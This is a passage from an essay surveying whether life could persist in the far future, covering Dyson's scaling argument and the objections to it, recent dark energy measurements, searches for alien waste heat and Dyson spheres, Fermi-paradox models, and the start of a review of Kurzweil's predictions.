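A force that drifted by one part in 10¹⁸ a year would have passed the Oklo test, yet over 10¹⁸ years the drift could add up to a complete change. Dyson's first assumption therefore has experimental support for roughly the first two rows of the table, and beyond that he was relying on simplicity.

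### Thinking more slowly in the cold

To find out whether life could survive all this, Dyson had to decide whether consciousness depends on the structure of a brain or on its material. If it depends on flesh and blood, life needs liquid water and a steady supply of energy, and it ends when the energy runs out. Dyson, who called himself a "philosophical optimist", assumed that consciousness depends on structure.

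He also proposed a scaling rule, under which an exact copy of a creature would live the same life at half the speed if every energy in its body and the temperature of its surroundings were halved. The rule is plausible because quantum mechanics links a system's energies to how fast it changes, but nobody can test it on a living thing.

Under this rule, the rate of thought is proportional to temperature. Each thought also produces a fixed amount of entropy, and the energy needed to get rid of entropy is proportional to temperature too. The power that life uses is therefore proportional to the square of the temperature:

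moments of thought per second = fT

power = kfQT²

Here T is the creature's temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Dyson set f so that a human at 300 K has one moment of thought per second. Q is the entropy each moment produces, about 10²³ bits for one person and 10³³ for all of humanity. A creature that halves its temperature thinks half as fast but uses a quarter of the power, so each joule supports twice as much thought.

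The need to get rid of waste heat stops life from lasting forever just by cooling down steadily. Dyson showed that the most heat a body can radiate at low temperatures is proportional to the cube of its temperature. Halving the temperature cuts the heat a creature produces to a quarter but the heat it can radiate to an eighth, so below a certain temperature it would produce more heat than it could radiate and would warm up. For a society as complex as humanity, with as much matter as the Earth's biosphere, the limit is around 10⁻²¹ K. A fixed lowest temperature means a fixed lowest power, so a finite store of energy would eventually run out.

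Dyson's solution was hibernation. Life would think for only a fraction g of the time but would radiate heat all the time. If g falls in proportion to temperature, the average heat produced falls as T³ and keeps pace with what life can radiate. Suppose that temperature falls as t^(−p), where t is the age of the universe. The totals from now to the infinite future are then:

total thought ∝ ∫ gT dt ∝ ∫ t^(−2p) dt, which is infinite if p is at most 1/2

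total energy ∝ ∫ gT² dt ∝ ∫ t^(−3p) dt, which is finite if p is more than 1/3

An integral of this kind is finite only if its integrand falls off faster than 1/t. When the exponent is between 1/3 and 1/2, the first integral is infinite and the second is finite, so life could have an infinite number of thoughts using only a finite amount of energy. In Dyson's universe the sky also cools faster than life does, so life always has somewhere colder to send its heat.

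In Dyson's example, where p = 3/8, life would have cooled from 300 K to 0.3 K by the time the universe is 100 million times as old as it is now. It would be awake for a thousandth of the time and think a thousandth as fast when awake, so a year's worth of human thought would take a million years. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as humanity could last forever on about as much energy as the Sun radiates in eight hours.

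An endless life would also need an endlessly growing memory. In September 1998, during a discussion of Dyson's paper on the Extropian mailing list, Sandberg (1998) calculated in *Re: Life in an Open Universe* that the memory must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps the computer takes. A memory of N bits has 2^N possible states, and once a computer has been through all of them, it must return to an earlier one and then repeat itself for ever.

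A memory that stores bits in atoms can't grow forever if the supply of atoms is finite. Dyson suggested storing information in a quantity that varies continuously, such as the angle between two stars, which future astronomers could measure to more and more decimal places as the universe expands. The capacity of such a memory would grow with the logarithm of time, slowly but without limit.

Dyson showed that if his scaling rules held, the energy budget did not rule out endless life. But he said he had no idea what would serve as muscles, nerves or a brain at such temperatures. His result is therefore weaker than one in exploratory engineering, which requires at least a crude design.

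### A lowest temperature for the universe

In 1998 two teams of astronomers observing exploding stars found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, the physicists Krauss and Starkman (1999) calculated what such a constant would mean for Dyson's plan.

Under a cosmological constant, accelerating expansion carries distant galaxies beyond a horizon. Krauss and Starkman estimated that in 150 billion years, light from everything outside our local supercluster will reach us stretched by a factor of more than 5,000, and that after about two trillion years nobody will be able to detect it. Any civilisation can therefore reach only a finite amount of energy. This limit alone doesn't damage Dyson's argument, because he needed only a finite amount.

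The more serious problem is that the horizon also produces a faint radiation with a constant temperature, about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K. Life can't cool below this without running a refrigerator, which would use more energy than it saved. Dividing Dyson's formula for power by his formula for the rate of thought gives the energy cost of each moment, kQT. If the temperature can't fall below T_min and the total energy is E, then:

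total moments of thought ≤ E / (kQT_min)

The total amount of thought is finite, however long life waits and however it divides its time between thinking and sleeping, but it is still enormous. At that lowest temperature, a society as complex as humanity would use about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules for each moment of thought. The energy that Dyson had allotted for eternity would be enough for some 10⁵⁰ moments, or more than 10⁴² years of experience at human speed.

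Dyson's two integrals still give the same answers for a universe that cools without limit, and Krauss and Starkman found no mistake in them. But astronomers no longer thought we lived in such a universe. Dyson had stated the assumption that failed, which was that the relevant physics was already known, but he identified proton decay as the danger, and both of his model universes lacked a cosmological constant.

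Krauss and Starkman also raised objections that apply to any universe that expands for ever, and these do challenge the plan itself. A hibernating society needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually break while nobody is awake to repair it. The society could keep spares, but to have any chance of lasting for ever it would have to make the risk of failure shrink quickly from one sleep to the next. It is hard to see how it could do that with a finite supply of parts.

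Their objection about radiators seems even harder to answer. Dyson's formula for shedding heat fails when the radiation's wavelength is much larger than the object emitting it. At 10⁻²¹ K, the typical wavelength is about 300 light years, so life would need a radiator on that scale to cool itself as efficiently as Dyson assumed.

### Dyson's analogue reply

Krauss and Starkman's most general objection is based on the gap between a finite object's lowest quantum energy level and the next. Once the temperature is far below that gap, the object can no longer absorb or emit energy. It might still store information, but it couldn't process any, so by Dyson's definition it would be dead.

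Dyson (2001), in *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, accepted this argument for digital life, which processes information using separate states such as ones and zeros, but denied that it applied to analogue life, which uses continuous quantities. His example was the Black Cloud from a novel by the astronomer Fred Hoyle, an intelligent cloud of dust grains that communicate through electric and magnetic forces. The cloud has to expand as it cools, and the number of quantum states open to each grain grows as the cloud's size to the power of 3/2. If the cloud becomes 100 times as wide, each grain has 1,000 times as many states, and there is never a fixed gap between energy levels.

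Dyson therefore thought that both sides were right, given their different ideas of life. This would be a problem for anyone who hopes to live for ever as a computer program. Dyson said he would choose the cloud every time. He called the argument a "friendly battle" in the abstract of a talk, NASA's *Life in the Universe*, and said neither side was willing to concede. In 2001 he was still expecting new arguments from Krauss and Starkman.

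Dyson's reply deals with the energy gap, but it doesn't remove the minimum temperature. By his account, the dust cloud expands because it cools. If it can't cool below 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K, it must eventually stop expanding, and its number of states must stop growing. Analogue life might escape the most general objection, but under a cosmological constant it would still have only a finite number of thoughts. There is also no evidence that such a cloud could think.

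### Tipler's collapsing universe

Dyson gave up on universes that stop expanding and collapse. In his calculation, the sky becomes hotter as the end approaches. Life that kept close to the sky's temperature would think faster and faster, but it would have only a finite number of thoughts before the end and would need infinite energy to have them.

Frank Tipler, a physicist at Tulane University, argued in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994) that a collapsing universe could supply infinite energy. He thought life would spread throughout the universe and steer its collapse so that space shrank faster in some directions than in others. Some parts of the sky would then be hotter than others, and life could draw power from the difference, as a steam engine does. Because this power would grow without limit, life could fit infinitely many thoughts into the finite time before the final moment, which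 Tipler called the Omega Point, and could use some of them to simulate everyone who had ever lived.

Tipler deserves some credit for making predictions that other scientists could check. His theory required the universe to collapse eventually, and he predicted that the Higgs boson, then undiscovered, would have a mass of about 220 GeV. In 1998 astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which makes a collapse much less likely. In 2012 physicists at CERN found the Higgs boson at about 125 GeV.

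Tipler kept the theory by arguing that future life would cancel the acceleration of the universe's expansion by annihilating ordinary matter. This argument makes the theory much harder to test, because no measurement of today's expansion can rule out something that life might do later.

Some Extropians followed these disputes closely. In October 1999 Sandberg told the mailing list that Krauss and Starkman's paper was "really bad news". Hal Finney, a programmer, pointed out in his reply, *Re: Cold and Dark?* (1999), that Tipler had already argued that life could not last in a universe that expands for ever. Finney didn't want to rule out Tipler's alternative. He wrote that the universe had "only appeared open for a couple of years", and that cosmologists would probably revise their picture of it a couple of times in the next twenty. But the cosmological constant was still the standard explanation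 in 2019, and the first serious challenge to it came in 2024.

### Sleeping until the universe is colder

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, used the cosmological constant to argue that civilisations should delay their computing. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit, known as the Landauer limit, is lower in colder surroundings. The sky is now at about 3 K, and in some 1.4 trillion years it will have cooled to the temperature of the cosmological horizon. Each joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits. A civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible should therefore collect its resources and sleep until then. Sandberg and colleagues called this aestivation, the biological term for sleeping through a hot summer, and offered it as a possible reason why we see no aliens.

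Sandberg and colleagues calculated that the energy in the Earth's mass would allow more computation in a universe that had cooled to about 10⁻³⁰ K than burning the whole observable universe would today. But using energy at that temperature would be almost impossible, because heat would escape so slowly that even a civilisation the size of a supercluster would have to pause for about 10¹⁷ years after erasing each bit. They thought 10⁻⁸ K was more realistic. At that temperature, the same energy would allow about 300 million times as much computation as it would today, rather than 10³⁰ times as much. Using up the fuel would take 5.7 × 10⁴⁴ years, so protons would have to last that long.

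They also considered a civilisation that finishes within 10³³ years, in case protons decay. They say it could perform 10⁸⁰ erasures, but their figures for its power and temperature give about 10⁹⁰.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) rejected the basic argument in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*. Charles Bennett co-founded the theory of reversible computing, and Robin Hanson is the economist who divided history into growth modes. The three argued that the resource a computer uses up is negentropy, which measures how far a system is from its greatest possible disorder. One bit of negentropy is enough to erase one bit of memory at any temperature.

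Suppose a civilisation has a hot rock and a cold one. It can run an engine on the heat that flows between them, use the work to erase memory, and send the waste heat into the cold rock instead of the sky. It can do this until the rocks reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends only on how far apart the temperatures were at the start, so it gains nothing by waiting for the sky to cool.

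Sandberg and colleagues had in effect assumed that all waste heat must go into space. Waiting helps only when there is nowhere else to put the heat. According to Bennett and colleagues, that happens only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every temperature difference within it. Even then, it could build a box around some of the background radiation and use that as another cold place to put heat, for as long as it had matter left to build with.

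The rebuttal seems right. The critics built an explicit model, reproduced the claimed benefit of waiting, and identified the assumption that produced it. They also confirmed with Sandberg that they had summarised his argument fairly. They acknowledge that their model leaves out much of what happens in a real expanding universe, such as the falling density of the background radiation, and that this might undermine both arguments. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) still lists aestivation among the possible explanations for the absence of aliens, while noting the thermodynamic criticism.

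This mistake was different from Dyson's. Better observations of the universe could not have corrected it, because the error was in the thermodynamics.

### Whether dark energy is changing

Krauss and Starkman's lowest temperature depends on dark energy staying constant for ever, but since 2024 there has been some evidence that it changes. It comes mainly from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which is mapping galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. Because of sound waves in the early universe, pairs of galaxies are slightly more likely to be a certain distance apart, now about 500 million light years. By measuring how large that distance looks at different times in the past, astronomers can work out how fast the universe was expanding.

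They describe dark energy by a number, w, its pressure divided by its energy density. For a cosmological constant, w is always exactly −1. To test for change, they fit a formula with two adjustable numbers:

w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

Here a is the size of the universe compared with today, w₀ is the present value of w, and wₐ measures how much w has changed. Physicists then calculate how much better this fits the data than a constant w does, and express the result in standard deviations, or sigma. If dark energy were constant, chance alone would produce a 3-sigma preference for change about once in 370 tries. Physicists usually want 5 sigma before they claim a discovery.

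DESI's first year of data, released in 2024, gave 2.6 sigma when combined with the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe, according to Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*. Three years of data raised this to 3.1 sigma, though the galaxy map alone gives only 1.7 sigma, according to *DESI DR2 Results II* (2025). Adding data on exploding stars made the result depend on which catalogue the team used. Researchers have since revised all three catalogues, and *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026) collects the new figures.

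| Catalogue of exploding stars, combined with DESI and the microwave background | March 2025 | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Pantheon+ | 2.8 sigma | 3.2 sigma |
| Union3 | 3.8 sigma | 3.4 sigma |
| Dark Energy Survey | 4.2 sigma | 3.2 sigma |

The revisions weakened the most striking result. *The Dark Energy Survey Supernova Program* (2025) attributes the fall from 4.2 to 3.2 sigma to better calibration of the brightness measurements, among other corrections. It puts the odds in favour of changing dark energy at about five to one, which it calls a weak preference. The three catalogues now agree, which removes one reason to distrust them, but they are not independent confirmations because all of them rely on the same galaxy map and on measurements of the same microwave background.

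The preference for dark energy that changes over time has survived two other checks in 2026. *A Unified Tracer Analysis of DESI DR2 Baryon Acoustic Oscillations* (2026) groups DESI's galaxies in different ways and finds a preference of between 3.2 and 3.4 sigma each time. *Modified recombination or dynamical dark energy (or both)?* (2026) allows for the possibility that cosmologists have misjudged how the first atoms formed, and finds that the preference hardly changes. However, *Late Time Dynamical Dark Energy and the CMB-Distance Ladder Tension* (2026) finds that the revised Dark Energy Survey catalogue doesn't strongly exclude a cosmological constant.

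Experts still disagree sharply about DESI's result. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, who is "very convinced" by it. The Cambridge cosmologist George Efstathiou told Schilling that the team put the chance of a fluke at one in 50,000, but that he was even more confident that their interpretation was wrong. The result is just over 3 sigma and depends on combining several kinds of data, so it seems worth taking seriously but not yet relying on. DESI has now mapped more than 47 million galaxies and quasars, and Centrum.cz expects the analysis of all five years of data in 2027.

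Even a discovery wouldn't settle the far future, because the formula for w is only a straight line fitted to the past. *Supernovae Unite* (2026), the largest combined catalogue of exploding stars, gives w₀ = −0.86 and wₐ = −0.60. If one extends the line with these values, the acceleration ends in about ten billion years, when the universe is 1.8 times its present size. But w then keeps rising without limit, which makes no physical sense. Extending a population curve to its singularity has the same problem, but here the data cover about ten billion years, while the claims about persistence concern at least 10¹⁴ years.

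If dark energy is constant, Krauss and Starkman's limit on the total number of thoughts stands. If it fades towards zero, the limit may disappear. The horizon's temperature is proportional to the expansion rate, so it would keep falling, and Dyson's integrals could apply again. Krauss and Starkman argued that a civilisation could collect only a finite amount of energy in that case too, but Dyson needed only a finite amount. Their objections about alarm clocks and radiators would still need an answer. Settlers might also be able to reach galaxies that a cosmological constant would have put permanently out of range.

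Sandberg and colleagues pointed out that a final temperature gives an aestivating civilization a reason to wake up. If dark energy faded, the universe would keep getting colder, so it would always seem better to wait a little longer, and the civilization might never use its resources.

If dark energy faded away completely in a spatially flat universe, as ours seems to be, gravity would slow the expansion for ever without reversing it. For the universe to collapse, the energy density of dark energy would have to become negative, and Schilling describes a "Big Crunch" as only a remote possibility. Dyson's calculation allows a finite number of thoughts in a collapsing universe. More would be possible only if Tipler is right about steering the collapse.

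## What the night sky says about expanding civilisations

Astronomers can already test one part of the far-future picture, though nobody can check a claim about the universe 10¹⁴ years from now. If intelligence tends to spread and rebuild its surroundings, civilisations older than ours should already have done so, and some of the results should be visible.

### From "Where are they?" to the Great Filter

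In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos "Where are they?" about extraterrestrial civilisations. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) estimates that a technological species would need 1 to 100 million years to spread through the galaxy, whose disc is about 10 billion years old. A civilisation that started just 100 million years before us could therefore have finished by now.

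The astrophysicist Michael Hart argued in 1975 that we see no aliens because there are none in our galaxy. He rejected explanations such as a lack of interest in travel or early self-destruction, because they would have to hold for every civilisation throughout its history, and a single exception could fill the galaxy. In 1980 Frank Tipler, who later proposed the Omega Point, extended the argument to machines that copy themselves. A civilisation would need to launch only a few, and he calculated that their descendants could explore the galaxy within 300 million years. Carl Sagan and William Newman answered that prudent civilisations would refuse to build machines that might multiply out of control. That may be true of most civilisations, but by Hart's reasoning it would have to be true of all of them.

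In the late 1990s Robin Hanson coined the term "Great Filter" for whatever stops dead matter from becoming an expanding civilisation. He listed nine steps, from a suitable star system through the first cells and tool-using animals to an explosion of settlement, and argued that at least one must be extremely improbable. We may have been lucky enough to pass that step already, but if it lies ahead, nearly every civilisation that reaches our stage fails. Nick Bostrom wrote in 2008 that he hoped Mars would turn out to be lifeless, because independent life there would suggest that the early steps are easy and so make a filter ahead of us more likely.

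Ray Kurzweil took a more optimistic view of the silence. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he argued that a civilisation needs at most a few centuries to go from its first computers to expanding at close to the speed of light. If there were many civilisations, some would be millions of years ahead of us, and their engineering would be hard to miss. He concluded that we are probably alone, and therefore the most advanced civilisation.

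Kurzweil's conclusion follows only if intelligence spreads in this way, which is what his sixth epoch claims. The silence therefore can't also count as evidence for the sixth epoch. His assumption about speed is also a problem, because light from a civilisation expanding at nearly the speed of light would reach us only shortly before the civilisation did. Distant civilisations could therefore exist without our seeing them. His argument works better for our own galaxy, which an expanding civilisation would have had ample time to fill.

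### Searching galaxies for waste heat

A civilisation that runs on starlight must eventually give off that energy as heat. At a few hundred kelvins, it radiates this heat as infrared light, mostly at wavelengths of around a hundredth of a millimetre. NASA's WISE satellite mapped the whole sky at such wavelengths in 2010.

In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015) used the WISE map to look for Type III civilisations, which use most of the starlight in a galaxy. They covered about 100,000 galaxies, a thousand times as many as the only earlier search. They started with 202,851 sources that looked larger than a point, removed artefacts and foreground objects, sorted 75,846 images by eye, and catalogued the 563 reddest sources. No galaxy was converting more than 85 per cent of its starlight into infrared.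 Only 50, including Arp 220, a galaxy full of newborn stars and dust, were bright enough in the infrared to be converting more than half.

If a fraction f of galaxies host these civilisations, the chance of finding none in N galaxies is (1 − f)^N. This chance falls to 5 per cent when f is about 3/N. Finding none in 100,000 galaxies therefore means that at most about one in 33,000 hosts a civilisation using more than 85 per cent of its galaxy's starlight. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) uses the same 3/N limit in a newer search of this kind.

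But a civilisation could enclose billions of stars in Dyson spheres and still stay below the 85 per cent threshold. Dust also absorbs starlight and glows in the infrared, so astronomers can't easily distinguish a dusty galaxy from a partly settled one. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* (2026) calls the 2015 limits conservative for this reason. Griffith and colleagues estimate that in elliptical galaxies without dust, waste heat amounting to a few per cent of the starlight would be noticeable.

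The astronomer Brian Lacki searched about three million galaxies in 2016, found nothing, and concluded that Type III societies effectively don't exist in the observable universe. According to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, his limits apply only to galaxies that are completely enclosed and very cold, so his conclusion goes well beyond his data. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review, instead suggests that searches for dimmed galaxies point to Type III civilisations concentrating in one place rather than spreading out. This assumes that such civilisations exist. The review also notes that we see distant galaxies as they were long ago, so a search of them can find only civilisations that arose early.

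### Seven candidates among five million stars

Searches within our galaxy can look for single Dyson spheres. *Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) started with about five million stars within 1,000 light years, of which about 320,000 had usable WISE detections at two long infrared wavelengths. The team compared these stars with 220,745 computer models of stars inside partial Dyson spheres, each blocking at least a tenth of the starlight, and about 11,000 of the stars fitted a model well. A neural network removed stars in nebulae, and further tests removed young, variable and faint sources, leaving 368. Inspecting the images ruled out all but seven, mostly because 328 were blends of two or more objects. The seven remaining candidates are all red dwarfs.

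Suazo and colleagues warned that it was "definitely premature" to attribute the infrared light to Dyson spheres. WISE images are blurry, so a distant galaxy almost directly behind a star can add its infrared light to the star's. They calculated that about two of their stars would have a suitable galaxy behind them by chance.

Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024), in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, soon found radio sources near candidates A, B and G. Ordinary red dwarfs rarely emit detectable radio waves, but active galaxies often do. Ren and colleagues thought dust-covered galaxies could probably account for all seven candidates. They used a figure for the density of such galaxies on the sky about 25 times the one behind Suazo's estimate of two, so neither calculation could settle the matter without better images. *High-resolution imaging of the radio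 source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere* (2025) reports follow-up imaging of the radio source near G.

The James Webb Space Telescope observed candidates D and E in the summer of 2025. In the fourth paper from *Project Hephaistos*, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) report a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star, far too close for WISE to separate them. Each star is brighter than its neighbouring galaxy at a wavelength of 5.6 micrometres, but the galaxy dominates at 10 and 15 micrometres, where the unexplained light was. This rules out Dyson spheres as the source of the unexplained light that made these two stars candidates.

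| Candidate | Evidence for a background galaxy |
|---|---|
| D and E | Webb images show a galaxy beside each star |
| B | Radio source 0.4 arcseconds away |
| C | Near-infrared companion 3.6 arcseconds away |
| G | Radio source 5 arcseconds away, and the infrared source is off-centre |
| A | Radio source 4.9 arcseconds away, suggestive |
| F | Marginal |

The judgements on A, B, C and F come from *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026), which used older images and catalogues. It found no obvious contamination of D, but Webb then showed a galaxy there, so a clean result from old images is weak evidence that a candidate is genuine. In the project's third paper, *Project Hephaistos*, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) examined the stars themselves, along with three additional ones. They found ordinary red dwarfs with no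 clear explanation for the infrared light, as one would expect if the light came from something other than the stars.

None of the seven candidates now looks like a promising Dyson sphere, though nobody has conclusively explained them all. The search covered five million stars, only about one in 20,000 of those in the galaxy, so it does not rule out civilisations that have enclosed a few stars or even a few million.

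### Why uncertainty makes an empty galaxy likelier

How surprising the silence is depends on how many civilisations we should have expected. Astronomers usually estimate this with the Drake equation, which the radio astronomer Frank Drake proposed in 1961:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

In the Drake equation, N is the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy and R is the number of stars that form each year. The next four factors are the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets around each of those stars, the fraction of habitable planets where life begins, and the fraction of planets with life that produce intelligence. The last two are the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable and the number of years they remain so. People typically put in one best guess for each factor and multiply them.

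Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox comes from using a single estimate for a chance that is very uncertain. Suppose the chance that a civilisation arises around a given star is equally likely to be two in a billion or one in a trillion. The average is about one in a billion, almost entirely because of the higher value, so we should expect about 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. If we treated that average as the true chance, the probability of an empty galaxy would be e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if the true chance is one in a trillion, the expected number is only 0.1 and the galaxy is empty about nine times out of ten. That case has a probability of one half, so the overall chance of an empty galaxy is about 45 per cent.

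Their own example uses nine factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2. Using the best guess of 0.1 for each again gives an expected 100 civilisations, but random sampling produces an empty galaxy 21 per cent of the time.

For the real calculation, Sandberg and colleagues gave each factor a range that reflects current knowledge. The origin of life is by far the most uncertain factor, since nobody knows how often chemistry produces it. They centred its range on one origin per habitable planet, which is generous, but allowed a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The resulting mean is 27 million civilisations per galaxy, and the median is 0.32. They then adjusted the results for different kinds of negative evidence.

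| Evidence taken into account | Chance we are alone in the galaxy | Chance we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisations around 1,000 stars checked | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No Type III civilisations in the 2015 infrared search | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

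The last row comes closest to Kurzweil's conclusion, but it is based on the assumption that civilisations spread across the galaxy if they arise. For someone who doubts this, one of the earlier rows is more suitable, and the odds there are nearer to even.

Sandberg and colleagues also conclude that the silence gives very little reason to fear for humanity's future. Failing to detect other civilisations mostly lowers estimates of the factors we know least about. In their model, it reduces the median estimate for the origin of life by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but the median lifetime of a civilisation by no more than about a factor of two. This is a good answer to the gloomier versions of the Great Filter, but it depends on the ranges they chose. They allowed the origin of life to vary over some 200 orders of magnitude, but the fraction of civilisations that become detectable over only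 two. They acknowledge that the conclusion could change if this fraction were radically uncertain, and it may well be, because nobody has observed a civilisation at that stage.

The general lesson about averages seems right regardless of these ranges. The 38 per cent figure is much less secure, because it mainly reflects how little chemists know about the origin of life.

### Grabby aliens and our early date

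Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, start from when humans appeared instead of from the lack of any sign of aliens. Suppose evolution must complete n hard steps, each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all within a time T is then proportional to Tⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 64 times the chance. Some small stars will last about 2,000 times as long as the Sun, so by this calculation most civilisations should arise around them in the distant future, and humans have arrived strangely early.

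Hanson and colleagues suggest that new civilisations can appear only before a deadline. In their three-parameter model, "grabby" civilisations expand at a constant speed, visibly change the regions they control, and prevent anyone else from arising there. Once they have filled the universe, no new civilisation can appear, so one that finds itself in empty space, as we do, must be early.

| Parameter | How they estimate it | Result |
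|---|---|---|
| Number of hard steps | Timing of events in Earth's history | About 6, plausibly 3 to 12 |
| Rate at which grabby civilisations appear | Our own date, treated as a typical one for such a civilisation to begin | Known to within about a factor of two |
| Speed of expansion | We see no regions that aliens control | More than half the speed of light |

Hard steps should be evenly spaced on average, so the length of the gaps gives an estimate of the number of steps. Earth will have been habitable for about 5.4 billion years, so e steps would leave gaps of about 5.4/(e + 1) billion years. Earth has about 1.1 billion habitable years left, which suggests four steps, but life appeared within about 0.4 billion years of Earth becoming habitable, which suggests twelve or thirteen.

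The argument for fast expansion relies on a selection effect. Slowly expanding civilisations would appear in our sky as regions much larger than the full Moon. If they expand at close to the speed of light, they would already have reached nearly every place from which we could see them, so we would not be there to look.

With these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and our descendants might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Each civilisation would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Toby Ord counted about 20 billion within our reach, so if this model is right, humanity would get well under 1 per cent of them.

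The model also gives little reason to expect quieter aliens nearby. We should expect even one other civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if more than 10,000 civilisations arise for each one that turns grabby. Someone who gives humanity a 1 per cent chance of expanding, and thinks we are typical, should therefore expect fewer than 0.01 earlier civilisations in the galaxy.

The puzzle of why we appeared so early disappears if small, long-lived stars can't support advanced life. Many astronomers suspect they can't, because these stars have violent flares and their planets may keep one side permanently in the dark. Hanson and colleagues reasonably reply that this assumes life must follow a path much like Earth's, but whether planets around small stars are habitable remains unsettled.

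*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* disputes the assumption that we would see an expanding civilisation. Machines might spread without capturing much starlight, so seeing no sign of expansion wouldn't show that nobody was expanding. The paper recommends looking for artefacts in the Solar System, for instance in images of the Moon. Hanson and colleagues accept that their estimate of how fast civilisations expand has no evidence behind it if the changes those civilisations make are too subtle for us to have noticed.

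More fundamentally, the model fits its parameters to very few facts. Its estimate of how fast civilisations expand comes from the fact that we see none, so that fact can't also count as evidence for the model. The date when humanity appeared is only a single observation. If grabby civilisations fill the universe, nearly all minds that ever exist may live inside them, which would make it odd that we don't. The model shows that a universe full of expanding civilisations is compatible with what we see, but it gives much weaker reason to think we live in one.

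### Three readings of the silence

Astronomers have in effect set an upper limit on the number of civilisations that expand visibly. That number is the total number of civilisations, multiplied by the fraction that survive long enough to expand and the fraction of survivors that expand visibly. Astronomers cannot tell from the limit alone which of these factors is small.

If intelligence is rare, the night sky is consistent with the singularitarian view. The stars within reach would be unclaimed, and the lack of signals from other civilisations would not suggest that settling those stars is difficult. But rarity would not be evidence that we will settle them, because we would have no other civilisation's history to learn from.

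If civilisations usually die out before they expand, we probably won't settle other galaxies either. But early extinction explains the silence only if almost no civilisation escapes it. Sandberg and colleagues point out that killing 99 per cent of civilisations would do little to resolve the Fermi paradox. Superintelligence is a poor candidate for the cause, even if it is dangerous, because a machine that destroyed its makers could still expand, for the same reasons that singularitarians give for expecting machines to seek matter and energy. It would explain the silence only if it then broke down or didn't expand.

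The remaining possibility is that civilisations survive but don't visibly expand. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* suggests that exponential growth may be unsustainable for any intelligent species, and other authors have proposed that aliens are asleep until the universe cools. An intelligence explosion could still happen, but Kurzweil's sixth epoch would not follow. Explanations that depend on choice face Hart's objection that one dissenting group would be enough to fill the galaxy. A physical obstacle would avoid that objection because it would stop every group. For example, probes might be unable to survive the journey or to copy themselves on arrival.

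Present observations can't distinguish these readings, so people's preferences mostly reflect what they already believed about biology, survival and spaceflight. Finding that life began separately on Mars or on one of Jupiter's moons would make rarity harder to defend, at least for the first steps towards a civilisation, and would make the two readings that are worse for the singularitarian view somewhat more likely.

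## How well long-range forecasts have done

Nobody can yet check a forecast about settling other galaxies. But singularitarians and their critics have made hundreds of predictions about years that have passed, and several groups have graded them.

### Dates, paths and limits

A forecast can be about a date, a path (the direction or order of events) or a limit. Kurzweil's claim that machines will reach human-level intelligence in 2029 is about a date. His claim that computing keeps getting cheaper, whichever technology supplies it, is about a path. The claim that no probe can travel faster than light is about a limit and, if true, holds in every year.

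Forecasters often predict a trend correctly but get its timing wrong. In 1972 someone predicted that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, quotes this as an example of a forecast precise enough to judge. The concentration was about 370 parts per million in 2000 and reached 380 around 2005. The forecast was false by a strict standard, but anyone who planned around it would have been well prepared.

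Waiting for the date to pass is a good way to test claims about dates, and it also works for claims about paths if somebody keeps the right records. It doesn't work for claims about limits, which physicists test by experiment and observation. For example, the discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating counted against Dyson's hope that thought could continue forever.

### Kurzweil's record

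Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) lists predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong, and claimed a success rate of 86 per cent. He called a prediction "essentially correct" if what it described was only a few years away, which he thought fair because he had made his predictions by decade. In an earlier count, which IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* examined, he had given himself 102 out of 108.

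Some of these marks require a generous reading. Kurzweil had predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counted iPods clipped to sleeves and phones in jacket pockets as examples. He had also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he counted cameras and music players as portable computers.

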